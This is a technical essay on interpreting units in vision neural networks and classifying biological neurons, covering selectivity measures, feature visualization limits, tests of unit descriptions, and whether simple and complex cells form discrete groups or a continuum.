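A selectivity score measures how strongly a unit prefers a given class, much as the modulation ratio F1/F0 measures sensitivity to phase. A researcher can use this score instead of finding a name for the unit.

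Suppose an experimenter tests a unit on 50,000 images, of which 50 show a teapot. The unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold on 40 of the teapot images and on 360 other images. The 20 images that activate it most all show teapots.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-image score: share of the top 20 that show teapots | 20/20 | 100% |
| Hit rate: share of teapots above the threshold | 40/50 | 80% |
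| Precision: share of images above the threshold that show teapots | 40/400 | 10% |
| False-positive rate: share of other images above the threshold | 360/49,950 | 0.7% |
| Intersection over union, counting images instead of pixels | 40/410 | 0.098 |

The unit is a perfect teapot detector when judged by its top images. It is a good one by hit rate, since it misses one in five teapots, but a poor one by precision, since nine out of ten images above the threshold show something else. It would also pass an intersection-over-union cut-off of 0.04.

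All of these figures are correct. Precision is low largely because teapots are rare. An image above the threshold is 100 times as likely to show a teapot as a random image, but that only raises the chance from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If half of the images showed teapots, the same hit rate and false-positive rate would give a precision of 99 per cent. Raising the threshold until only the top 20 images remained would also increase precision, to 100 per cent, but would cut the hit rate to 40 per cent.

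### Gale and colleagues' comparison

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found disagreements like this among real units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 5,210 randomly selected units: 233 from conv5, the last convolutional layer, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7. Every unit in fc6 and fc7, the next two layers, takes input from the whole image.

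Two of their scores came from earlier studies that had reported highly selective units. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues had asked people to label the 60 images that activated each unit most, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent showed the same object. Gale and colleagues approximated this top-image score with ImageNet's own class labels. The other score, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares a unit's average activation for one class, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_B:

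CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_B)/(μ_A + μ_B).

The name stands for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. For activations that are never negative, 1 is the highest possible score.

They also used stricter tests. A unit is "localist" for a class if every image of that class activates it more than any image of another class does. Recall with perfect precision is a graded version of this test. It is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image of other classes. Maximum informedness is the largest difference between the unit's hit rate and false-positive rate across all classes and thresholds.

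In fc7, 14 units had top-image scores above 0.9 and 1,487 had CCMAS scores above 0.9, but no unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall with perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 with a top-image score of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. For that unit, 92 per cent of the Monarch images ranked below at least one image of something else.

Gale and colleagues examined another apparent Monarch detector, unit 1199 in fc6, in more detail. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs. But the data contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that passed only those 60 images would have a hit rate of 5 per cent. Seventy-two Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold that gave this score were not Monarchs.

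They give the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also preferred Monarchs. The figure looks slightly too high, because with 1,241 Monarchs among 721,536 images, an informedness of 0.91 allows at most about 98 per cent of the images above the threshold to show something else. At 98 per cent, the unit would still be a poor detector on its own, but Monarchs would be about 11 times as common above the threshold as in the whole collection, so the unit's activation would carry a good deal of information about them.

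Which units were most selective also depended on the score. The table shows some extreme cases, with top-image scores based on 100 images instead of 60.

| Unit | Top-image score | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, unit 255 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| conv5, unit 0 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Across all the units, the correlation between these two scores was 0.38, and each had a correlation of about 0.15 with maximum informedness. CCMAS was often high for several classes at once. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan, at 14 per cent. A unit that is inactive for most images can get a high CCMAS from a few strong responses, and a unit that responds to only one image scores 1.

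Gale and colleagues then examined units that Network Dissection had named "bus" in one VGG-16 network and two versions of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from three classes of bus. Every unit responded more to buses on average, but at least 40 of each unit's top 100 images belonged to other classes. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest intersection over union for "bus", 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images. Another unit scored 0.08 but had 58. Some of the apparent errors may be correct responses, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label and a bus may appear in a picture of something else, but this is unlikely to explain a top 100 with no labelled buses.

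Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They also admitted that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology, and suggested that a unit might reasonably qualify if, at some threshold, it had more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They accepted that unit 1199 responds to features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. Their evidence is strong against the claim that such a unit identifies Monarchs by itself, but much weaker against the claim that it detects something ImageNet has no label for, such as a wing pattern.

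### Can a generated image show what a unit detects?

In feature visualization, a person names what the generated image shows, so no list of classes is needed. Gale and colleagues tested how well this works with a method designed to produce realistic images. They showed people panels of 100 images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for 59 per cent of output units, but for only 4 per cent of units in conv5 and 3 per cent in fc6. For one conv5 unit, the viewers named dogs and the top photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The question excluded textures and shapes, so a unit that clearly detected curves would have counted as a failure.

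An image generated to activate a unit may not reveal how the network handles photographs, even when people agree on what the image shows. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1's output units. If an image generated for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations from generated images with those from photographs of the same class, layer by layer, on a scale where 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The generated images scored about 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

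Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose an observer knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and one image that produces each. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the guess is off by at least that much on some image. For example, two units might both respond most to the same curve, although one of them responds almost as strongly to printed text. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that visualizations are usually misleading. The researchers showed separately that someone who controls a network can deliberately make its visualizations misleading, with little or no effect on how it classifies photographs.

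These results weaken the evidence for the curve detectors only a little. Geirhos and colleagues tested images generated for output units, whereas the curve detectors are much earlier in the network. The Circuits team also used photographs, drawings and weights to study the curve detectors. The results matter more for the many units that the team spent only a few minutes on. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest what a unit does and other methods to confirm it.

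### Testing a description

A description of a unit should let someone predict its activations. To test this, an experimenter takes images that weren't used to choose the description, asks a person or a model which ones fit it, and compares the answers with the unit's activations. If the description is "teapot", the images with teapots should have high activations and the rest low ones. Most studies with human judges have shown them only the images that activate the unit most. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how well a description fits a unit's activations across all images. It cuts the cost about thirtyfold by choosing the most useful images to show the judges.

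*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead generates the test images by giving the unit's description to a text-to-image model. It then compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on ordinary photographs, using two measures. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the photograph does, so chance gives 0.5. MAD is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

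As a check, Kopf and colleagues used output units from four networks. Average AUCs were 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random names. They then tested descriptions of 50 units near the end of each of six networks. MILAN's averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, not far from chance, while CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A third method, INVERT, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses names by maximizing AUC. Descriptions of earlier layers generally scored lower. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the test, because its descriptions included "white areas" and "nothing", which a program cannot easily draw.

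These tests also need checking, because a measure can favour names that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" unit responds only to the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
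|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the activating images cannot tell that "pet" is better than "animal". Someone who looks only at images that fit the name, as in a test with generated pictures, cannot tell that it is better than "dog". Intersection over union picks out the right name because it counts both kinds of error. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, the reverse of the usage in the teapot example, because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activation.)

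They turned this idea into two tests. The first randomly deletes half of a unit's correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. The researchers applied both tests to 18 measures, using real units from vision and language models as well as idealized ones. A measure passed if its score fell in more than 90 per cent of cases on every test.

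The five measures that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (a combination of hit rate and precision, unrelated to the F1 in the modulation ratio), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes hit rate and precision at every threshold. Judging only the top images failed completely on extra labels, because wrong labels on other images cannot affect the score. CoSy's two measures failed on missing labels; among real units, MAD fell in only 60 per cent of cases and the relevant form of AUC in 53 per cent. For example, if half the teapots lose their labels at random, the average activation for the teapots still labelled stays about the same.

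CoSy's generated pictures show only what a unit's description names, not everything else that may activate the unit, so its results are better evidence against a description than for one. If pictures of teapots don't activate a "teapot" unit, something is wrong with the description or the pictures. But a polysemantic unit that responds to both windows and whiskers could score high for "window" alone.

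Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose correct names they knew. Correlation was best at separating right names from wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Intersection over union, the formula Network Dissection uses, did fairly well at 0.81, though this is not evidence for Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. MAD scored 0.70. Most hidden units have no known correct name, and the researchers describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

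Newer work has only partly followed their advice. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to improve a unit's name over several rounds, still uses CoSy for evaluation. LINE generates pictures of candidate concepts during its search, and CoSy also tests names on generated pictures, so it may favor LINE's names. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each feature from up to five top examples, then computes F1 on other examples that activate the feature and on random negatives. F1 passed the 2025 tests, but correlation failed them when half of the images came from the top of the range and half were random. A similar choice of examples could give broad names F1 scores that are too high.

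### What agreement between measures would show

If tests with different weaknesses lead to the same name, the name is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test. Hit rate, precision and intersection over union are all calculated from the same few counts, so they are not independent tests. Agreement between results from photographs, drawings and edited images would be better evidence, and there is some for the curve detectors. By contrast, if Olah and colleagues are right about what the whisker unit detects, "cat" would be too broad a name for it, because the name includes cats whose whiskers do not point left. The name would also be too narrow if left-pointing whiskers on other animals activate the unit.

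Even if different measures of a unit's activity agree, they cannot establish that the unit belongs to an intrinsic kind. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all the tests of unit descriptions in 19 studies use only two lists of numbers: the unit's activations on a set of images and how well each image fits the description. Two units with the same activations must therefore get the same score for the same description, even if their weights differ. Editing or generating images adds entries to the lists but does not remove this limit.

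For example, at least one of two opposite edge filters always has zero activation, so the sum of their activations equals the larger one. A unit that adds these activations and a unit that picks the larger would therefore respond identically to every image, and no test of activity could tell them apart. Deciding whether they belong to the same kind requires examining their wiring and judging how much the difference matters.

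The same problem affects whole classes of units. Even if every test confirmed that a hundred units detect buses, some might do so by combining detectors for wheels and windows, and others by responding to a colour and a shape that rarely occur together except on buses. Matching scores would therefore not establish that the units form an intrinsic kind, because the members of such a kind must share a cause.

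Disagreement between measures also does not rule out an intrinsic kind, because the tests may not include the right name. High-low frequency detectors, for example, share a clear pattern of weights and help later units find boundaries. But a researcher who could name units only after objects, materials and colours might name one detector after feathers and another after microphones, and would have no reason to group the two together.

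## Whether units form separate groups or a continuum

A unit can keep its label under every test and still not belong to a separate group. A person who is tall in inches is also tall in centimetres, but there is no gap in height between tall people and everyone else, so someone has to decide where "tall" begins. If the units of a network vary continuously from simple to complex, researchers can measure where each one lies, but they have to choose how many types to name and where each type begins and ends.

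### How to test for groups

Suppose that each unit has a single score, such as its modulation ratio. Two groups might then appear as two peaks in the distribution of scores. Hartigan's dip test checks whether such peaks could be due to chance. Let F(x) be the share of units with a score of x or less. The dip is the distance between F and the closest curve of the same type that belongs to a distribution with one peak:

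dip = min over G of max over x |F(x) − G(x)|,

where G ranges over all single-peaked distributions. The experimenter draws many random samples of the same size from an evenly spread population and counts how many have a dip at least as large as the real one. If very few do, a single peak is an unlikely explanation.

The test can mislead because it detects peaks, which don't always correspond to groups. A threshold can produce two peaks in a smooth population, and two overlapping groups can form a single peak. Small samples also have large dips by chance, so a test on a few dozen units will detect only the clearest gaps.

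When each unit has several scores, researchers usually use a clustering algorithm. In k-means, for example, the researcher chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the units. It assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means returns k clusters even when the data has no groups, so researchers need a further test to tell whether the units form separate groups.

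One test scores how well the clusters are separated. The silhouette of a unit is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other units in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The highest possible value is 1. Another test is stability. The researcher clusters random samples of the units, or repeats the whole analysis from a different random start, and checks whether the same units end up together.

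A population with no gap can still score well on both silhouette and cluster stability. If a thousand units are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means with k set to 2 cuts the line near 0.5, and the average silhouette is about 0.63. The clusters are also stable, because the cut falls near 0.5 in every random sample.

Researchers can guard against this by comparing the score with that of a null population, made up of simulated units that have the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real ones but no groups. They usually draw the simulated units from a normal distribution. But a normal distribution cut in half has an average silhouette of only about 0.55, and with a thousand units the difference between that and the evenly spread population's 0.63 is much too large to be chance. Researchers using this test would therefore wrongly conclude that the evenly spread population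 has two groups. The result shows only that the units are not normally distributed, which could be true for many reasons. For example, curve detectors arranged in a ring by orientation would also differ from a normal distribution without forming groups.

Unstable clusters are also ambiguous. There may be no groups, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong number of clusters. If there are three equally distant groups and the algorithm is set to find two, it may merge a different pair each time it runs.

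Reliable differences between cells do not show that the cells fall into separate types. In *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, the researchers split the recordings from each of 21 retinal cells into two halves and clustered the halves as if they were separate cells. The nearest neighbour of each half was the other half of the same cell, but the distances between different cells were spread continuously. The researchers could sort some of the cells into five subclasses, but they found no more reason in the data to stop at five than to treat every cell as its own type.

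### From texture detectors to shape detectors

The most direct study of this question in a trained vision network is *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018). Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for invariance in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Ordinary feature visualization can miss invariance because it gives the same picture for a unit that responds at every phase, but slightly more at one of them, as for a simple unit that responds only at that phase.

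They therefore searched for a batch of n images at once. The images start as random noise, and the computer changes them to increase

L = Σ y(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y(xᵢ) is the unit's activation for image i, and P(xᵢ) is the probability of the image according to a separate model of natural images. The last term is the distance d between the activations that the two most similar images in the batch produce in the layer before the unit. The constants α and λ set the weights of the second and third terms. All the images have the same overall contrast, so the computer cannot raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

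For a complex unit, maximizing the smallest distance between images in a batch spreads them evenly over all phases. Maximizing the average distance instead puts half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, with none in between. In a trial on a model complex cell with imperfect invariance, four of six searches ended at the same image when λ was 0. With a suitable λ, the six images covered the full range of phases.

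If λ is too large, the images become diverse but no longer activate the unit. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum. They chose the 90 per cent threshold by inspecting the resulting images.

They applied this to all 256 units of a layer called conv3_1, and compared them with units from the same architecture with random weights. Every trained unit was more invariant than the random ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the invariance. In the trained layer, the smallest distance between images could grow by a factor of two to 100 before the activation dropped below 90 per cent. The factor of 100 should not be taken too literally, because it compares the batch with one found at λ = 0. If the images in that batch were nearly identical, even a modest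 distance would be a large multiple of theirs.

The pictures suggested two kinds of invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of its lines. Another responded to a circular shape of various sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its patch. Cadena and colleagues called units like the first texture detectors and units like the second shape detectors, and devised an index for each property.

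The shift invariance index measures whether the pattern can shift position and still activate the unit. The computer makes an image twice as wide as the unit's patch and adjusts it until patches cut from anywhere in the image activate the unit as much as possible. The index is the average activation for these patches divided by the average for the diverse images found earlier. It is high for the grid unit and low for the circle unit.

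The linear combination index measures a unit's tolerance to small deformations. The researchers took six diverse images for a unit, averaged them pixel by pixel in all 15 possible pairs, and restored the contrast. The index is the unit's average activation for the 15 blends divided by its average activation for the original images. The grid unit scores low because blending two grids with different orientations destroys both, while the circle unit scores high because a blend of two slightly different circles still resembles a circle.

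In many layers, most clearly in the third block, units that scored high on one index tended to score low on the other. A unit can score high on both under the definitions, and an ideal complex unit would, because blending two gratings of the same orientation and bar width gives another such grating at a different phase.

Cadena and colleagues concluded that texture and shape detectors lie at the two ends of a spectrum. Their plots support a trade-off, but they did not test for a gap between the two types. Either a smooth spectrum or two partly overlapping groups would produce a negative correlation. The two labels began as descriptions of striking examples, a habit De Valois and colleagues distrusted in physiologists.

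The researchers then repeated the analysis on ResNet-50, a network in which the input to a block of layers can also bypass it. In the early layers, whose units see patches of about the same size, the images were less diverse than in VGG-19 at the 90 per cent level. Almost no units were phase-invariant by the first index, although tolerance to small deformations was common. One end of the spectrum can therefore be nearly empty in one network and well populated in another, even when both were trained on the same photographs and classify them about equally well. We therefore cannot infer from a histogram of VGG-19 units how many groups vision networks have in general.

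### Modulation before and after the ReLU

Mechler and Ringach argue that a threshold can create two peaks, which would be easy to test in an artificial network. An experimenter would measure each unit's response to gratings at many phases, as for the modulation ratio, but record the pre-activation as well as the activation. If the pre-activations give one peak and the activations give two, the ReLU has produced the apparent groups. If the pre-activations already give two peaks, the groups come from the units' inputs.

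The modulation ratio is unsuitable for the first half of this test. Pre-activations can be negative, so their mean over all phases can be close to zero. Suppose a filter gives a pre-activation of b + cos φ, where b is its bias. Its F1 is 1 and its F0 is b, so its ratio is 1/b. Two almost identical filters, with biases of 0.01 and −0.01, would therefore have ratios of 100 and −100.

A better measure would compare the part of the response that depends on phase with the part that does not, and ignore the bias. One possibility is

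PM = V/(V + D),

where PM stands for phase modulation. V is √2 times the standard deviation of the response over all phases, which equals the amplitude if the response is a pure cosine wave. D is the size of the difference between the mean response to the grating and the response to a blank grey image. PM runs from 0, for a response that is the same at every phase, to 1, for one that only swings around its blank level. It uses the standard deviation instead of F1 so that it also registers variation that repeats twice per cycle.

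The table gives PM for five idealized units, with each filter's response to the grating set to an amplitude of 1.

| Unit | PM before ReLU | PM after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 | 0.63 |
| One filter with a bias of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of one pair of opposite ReLU units | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sum of two such pairs, a quarter-cycle apart | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The same sum with a bias of −1.2 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

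Before the ReLU, the filter with a bias of 2, which looked complex by its modulation ratio, gets the same score as any other single filter. The last unit's input barely depends on phase, but the ReLU cuts off all but the peaks of its small ripples, so the output is zero for part of every cycle.

In a network's first layer, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias. Its mean over evenly spaced phases therefore equals its value for a blank image, and every unit has a PM of 1 before the ReLU. The comparison is informative only from the second layer onwards. PM is also a ratio, which can stretch some parts of a distribution and squeeze others. It would be safer to plot V against D, with one point per unit, and look for two separate clusters.

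Antolík and colleagues compared modulation ratios calculated from spikes and from membrane potential in their simulated cat cortex. By the spike-based ratios, most cells in layer 4 were simple and most in layer 2/3 were complex, and the pooled ratios had two peaks. The pooled ratios from membrane potential had only one. The modellers had given the two layers different wiring rules, so a single peak before the spike threshold does not show that all the cells are wired alike, even when the threshold appears to have split a continuum.

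A unit's PM also depends on the contrast of the stimulus. If the contrast of the grating doubles, the PM of the last unit in the table drops from 0.54 to 0.21 after the ReLU, because its input then stays above the threshold throughout the cycle. Physiologists have seen a similar change in real cells, with complex cells becoming sensitive to phase when contrast is low. A threshold could explain this change in the spikes, but *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports the same shift in the voltage below the threshold, and the researchers attribute this shift to feedback within the cortex. A cell's place between simple and complex is therefore not entirely fixed, whether or not the threshold plays a part. Anyone testing a network would need to repeat the test at several contrasts, since a gap that appeared at only one would be a poor basis for sorting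 the units.

### Neurons sorted by a fitted parameter

Physiologists can also fit a small network to each neuron's responses and use the fitted numbers to place the neuron on the scale. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, did this for 168 neurons from two visual areas in cats. In their model, copies of one filter cover the receptive field. Each copy's output passes through a function that keeps positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number α. The model then adds up the results, giving more weight to positions near the centre, and applies a threshold.

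The function of x can be rewritten as

G(x) = ½(1 + α) x + ½(1 − α) |x|.

If α is 1, only the first part remains, and the model reduces to a single filter followed by a threshold, which describes a simple cell. If α is 0, each copy acts like a ReLU unit, and the sum describes a complex cell that pools several simple ones. If α is −1, only |x| remains. Intermediate values give intermediate cells. The model has a separate threshold at the end, so α describes the cell's input before that threshold, where Mechler and Ringach expected to find a continuum.

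The fitted values ranged from below zero to about 1. In the 29 neurons for which the researchers could compare the two measures, the correlation between α and the modulation ratio was 0.84. Hartigan's dip test gave no significant sign of two peaks in either area. The dip was 0.03 in both, with p = 0.45 for the 104 neurons in one area and p = 0.83 for the 64 in the other. The p-value is higher in the smaller sample because chance produces larger dips when there are fewer neurons.

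Nguyen and colleagues conclude that cells can vary continuously between simple and complex. The result fits that view, but it is weak evidence against two groups. A sample of about a hundred can easily fail to reveal two peaks. The model also explained less of the variance in responses to new images for the 29 complex cells (22 per cent on average) than for the simple cells (44 per cent). The values of α are therefore probably less accurate for complex cells, and these errors could hide a real gap between the two groups.

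Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, used a different scale for neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to generate 100 images that should excite the neuron strongly. They then predicted its responses in two ways, either from the single most useful image or from several shifted versions of one pattern, and calculated

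complexness = 1 − R_simple/R_complex,

where each R is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They called a neuron complex-like if its complexness was above 0. By this rule, 258 of 997 neurons were complex-like, or 26 per cent.

If the search finds no shifted versions, the two predictions are identical and complexness is exactly 0. The method itself therefore puts many neurons on the line at 0, and the line does not come from a gap in the data. The share of complex-like cells ranged from 22 to 36 per cent, depending on the researchers' rules for including neurons. On simulated cells of two kinds, the method correctly identified 89 per cent of the simple ones and 85 per cent of the complex ones. It can therefore sort cells reasonably well if two kinds exist, but it would have produced two classes even if they did not.

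Ukita and colleagues also checked whether the classes were related to the neurons' positions, not just their responses. Across about 129,000 pairs of neurons, they found no sign that cells with similar complexness lay close together. By contrast, Cagnol and colleagues found a difference between upper and deep complex cells in cats, though Ukita and colleagues compared only neurons at the same depth.

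### Clustering neurons by what they compute

A single scale can hide groups that differ in other ways. Since 2018, several teams have therefore clustered neurons by their whole pattern of responses. They train one network, called a digital twin, to predict the responses of thousands of neurons. The network's earlier layers compute a set of features shared by all the neurons, and each neuron has its own list of weights on those features. Neurons with similar lists respond to similar things, so the researchers can cluster the lists.

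*A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes 16 groups of neurons. The researchers defended these groups as "useful in a practical sense" because the groups compactly summarized the features that matter most to a large share of the neurons. Olah and colleagues said something similar about their "categories of convenience".

In *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2022) recorded more than 45,000 neurons in seven mice and modelled up to 2,000 from each. They designed the network so that two neurons would get the same list of 128 weights if they differed only in position and preferred orientation. Without this design, the neurons might have split into groups simply because they responded to different parts of the visual field.

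The lists formed a continuum with about 30 denser regions. The researchers found no strong evidence for discrete types, but used k-means with 50 clusters to make the population easier to describe. They then checked the clusters by measuring properties such as phase invariance. All 50 clusters differed from the overall population in at least one property, and 15 differed in every property tested. Clusters with randomly chosen members showed almost no such differences, so the lists do carry information about the neurons' behaviour. However, these results don't establish that the neurons form separate groups, because 50 slices of a smooth population would also differ from the average. A better comparison would be with slices of a simulated population that had no dense regions.

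Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most Discriminative Stimuli for Functional Cell Type Clustering*, looked instead for stimuli that would tell groups apart. Their algorithm begins with random clusters. For each cluster c, it searches for a stimulus x that maximizes

J = log { exp[r_c(x)/τ] / ( (1/K) Σ exp[r_k(x)/τ] ) },

where r_k(x) is the average response of cluster k, K is the number of clusters, and τ controls how heavily the score penalizes responses from the wrong clusters. The algorithm then moves each neuron to the cluster whose stimulus excites it most and searches again. It also tries splitting each cluster, and keeps the new parts if the average of J improves.

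Burg and colleagues tested their method on the retina, where biologists have good evidence of discrete types. The mouse retina has at least 32 types of ganglion cell by their responses to light, and researchers have since matched many of these to differences in genes and shape. The test used 2,448 cells that another program had assigned to 17 of the types. The algorithm found seven clusters, mostly by merging types that behave alike. For example, 93 per cent of the cells in each of two fast-responding types went into the same cluster. A method that looks for groups in responses can therefore find too few groups even where distinct types exist. Some of the 17 labels may also contain errors, since a program assigned them.

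The latest of these studies is the strongest evidence so far for a continuum in the mouse cortex. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, built a preference for clusters into the training. Their reasoning was that if discrete types exist, a network pushed towards clusters should find the same ones every time. The total loss is

L = L_prediction + β L_cluster,

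where the second term is small when each neuron's list of weights lies close to one cluster centre and far from the others. The number β sets the strength of the push.

To measure stability, they trained the network from three different random starts and compared the resulting clusters using the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E).

S is the number of neuron pairs that share a cluster in both runs. E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs that share a cluster within a single run. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

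In a marmoset's retina, the index was 0.96, and the clusters matched the known cell types almost perfectly. In the primary visual cortex of mice, Nellen and colleagues tried between 5 and 60 clusters. They expected a clear peak at the true number of clusters, if there was one. The added term roughly doubled the index compared with ordinary clustering, but no number of clusters stood out. They concluded that the neurons probably form a continuum with some local structure.

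They also showed that an algorithm can easily create artificial groups. As they raised β, two-dimensional maps of the neurons broke up into separate islands, but beyond a certain point the network's predictions got worse and the clusters became no more stable. The islands appeared because training had erased real differences between neurons. Someone who saw only the maps would have concluded that the mouse cortex has discrete types.

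This negative finding is more convincing than most because the retina result shows that the method can detect distinct types. But the marmoset data came from a small set of labelled cells of four very different types. The finer types that Burg and colleagues' method merged would be a harder test, and types in the cortex might be at least as hard to separate as those.

### Tests without categories

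Some neuroscientists have asked whether a population of neurons has any categories at all. They describe each neuron by a vector of several numbers, such as how much its activity depends on the stimulus and on the animal's choice. If neurons came in types, many vectors would point in nearly the same direction, and the angle between each vector and its nearest neighbours would be smaller than in a null population. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland applied this kind of test in 2014 to neurons in the rat parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions, and found no categories. Posani and colleagues later compared many areas of the mouse cortex with null populations and found that categories within an area were rare and occurred mostly in areas that receive sensory input.

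These tests do not require the researcher to choose a number of clusters, but their results still depend on the null population and on the properties measured. They cannot detect a category whose units differ from others only in a property that was not measured.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues measured three long-studied properties of visual neurons in mice: phase invariance, surround suppression (a weaker response when a pattern extends beyond the receptive field), and cross-orientation inhibition (a weaker response when a second grating crosses the preferred one). The three were uncorrelated across more than 10,000 modelled neurons, and the clusters covered every combination of them, including all and none. Under Boyd's standard, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties, but in these mice the researchers could infer almost nothing about the other two properties from knowing that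 a neuron was phase-invariant.

Separate groups can exist even when two properties are uncorrelated. For example, four tight groups at the corners of a square have no correlation between their horizontal and vertical positions. In this case, though, the researchers found a continuum. Complexity still had some predictive value, since phase invariance correlated with how sharply a neuron was tuned to orientation.

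The same test would be simple to run on a network's units. An experimenter could measure the phase modulation, orientation tuning and preferred size of every unit in a layer, and check whether the properties tend to occur together. If units with low phase modulation also shared several other properties that low modulation does not guarantee, "complex" would be a more informative label than it appears to be in the mouse.

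### Whether a kind needs sharp edges

The best evidence that a layer's simple and complex units form two groups would be two clouds, with few units in between, on a plot of V against D before the ReLU. Each unit should stay in its cloud at other contrasts and with patterns other than gratings. If the clouds appeared only after the ReLU, the threshold account would be right for that layer. A single cloud at both stages could mean either a true continuum or two groups that overlap on these measures, and the experimenter would have to examine the weights to tell which.

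A clear gap between groups of units would be useful because everyone could draw the boundary in the same place. But Boyd's standard depends on a common cause, so a gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intrinsic kind. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues point out that recent work on the genes, shapes and electrical properties of cortical neurons suggests broad families whose members vary continuously. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which have rotated copies of one pattern of weights, may be such a family.

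Simple and complex units are a harder case, because the continuum runs between the two classes rather than within one. If the amount of feedback or pooling varies smoothly across units, every unit has the same kind of cause to a different degree, and a single number describes a unit better than either name. If two distinct wiring patterns produce overlapping scores, the names still refer to something real, although nobody could apply them reliably from responses alone. In both cases, a statement such as "a quarter of the units are complex" depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off, but an explanation of how a particular unit becomes tolerant of phase does not.

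## Whether the classes appear without training and recur across networks

If training produces a class of units, the class should be missing from an untrained network. Researchers check this by running the same analysis on a network whose weights are still random, called an untrained control. A class that also appears there cannot be evidence of what training built. Researchers also compare networks that started from different random weights, or that have different designs or tasks. A class that recurs in many of them is less likely to be an accident of one network.

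### Simple and complex units with random weights

The modulation ratio shows why the control matters. Any weighted sum of a grating's pixels varies as a cosine with the grating's phase, so every first-layer unit in an untrained network without biases has a ratio of about 1.57, like the single filter described earlier. A random filter is only weakly tuned to orientation, so it would not be a simple unit in the full sense, but the ratio alone does not distinguish it from a trained Gabor filter.

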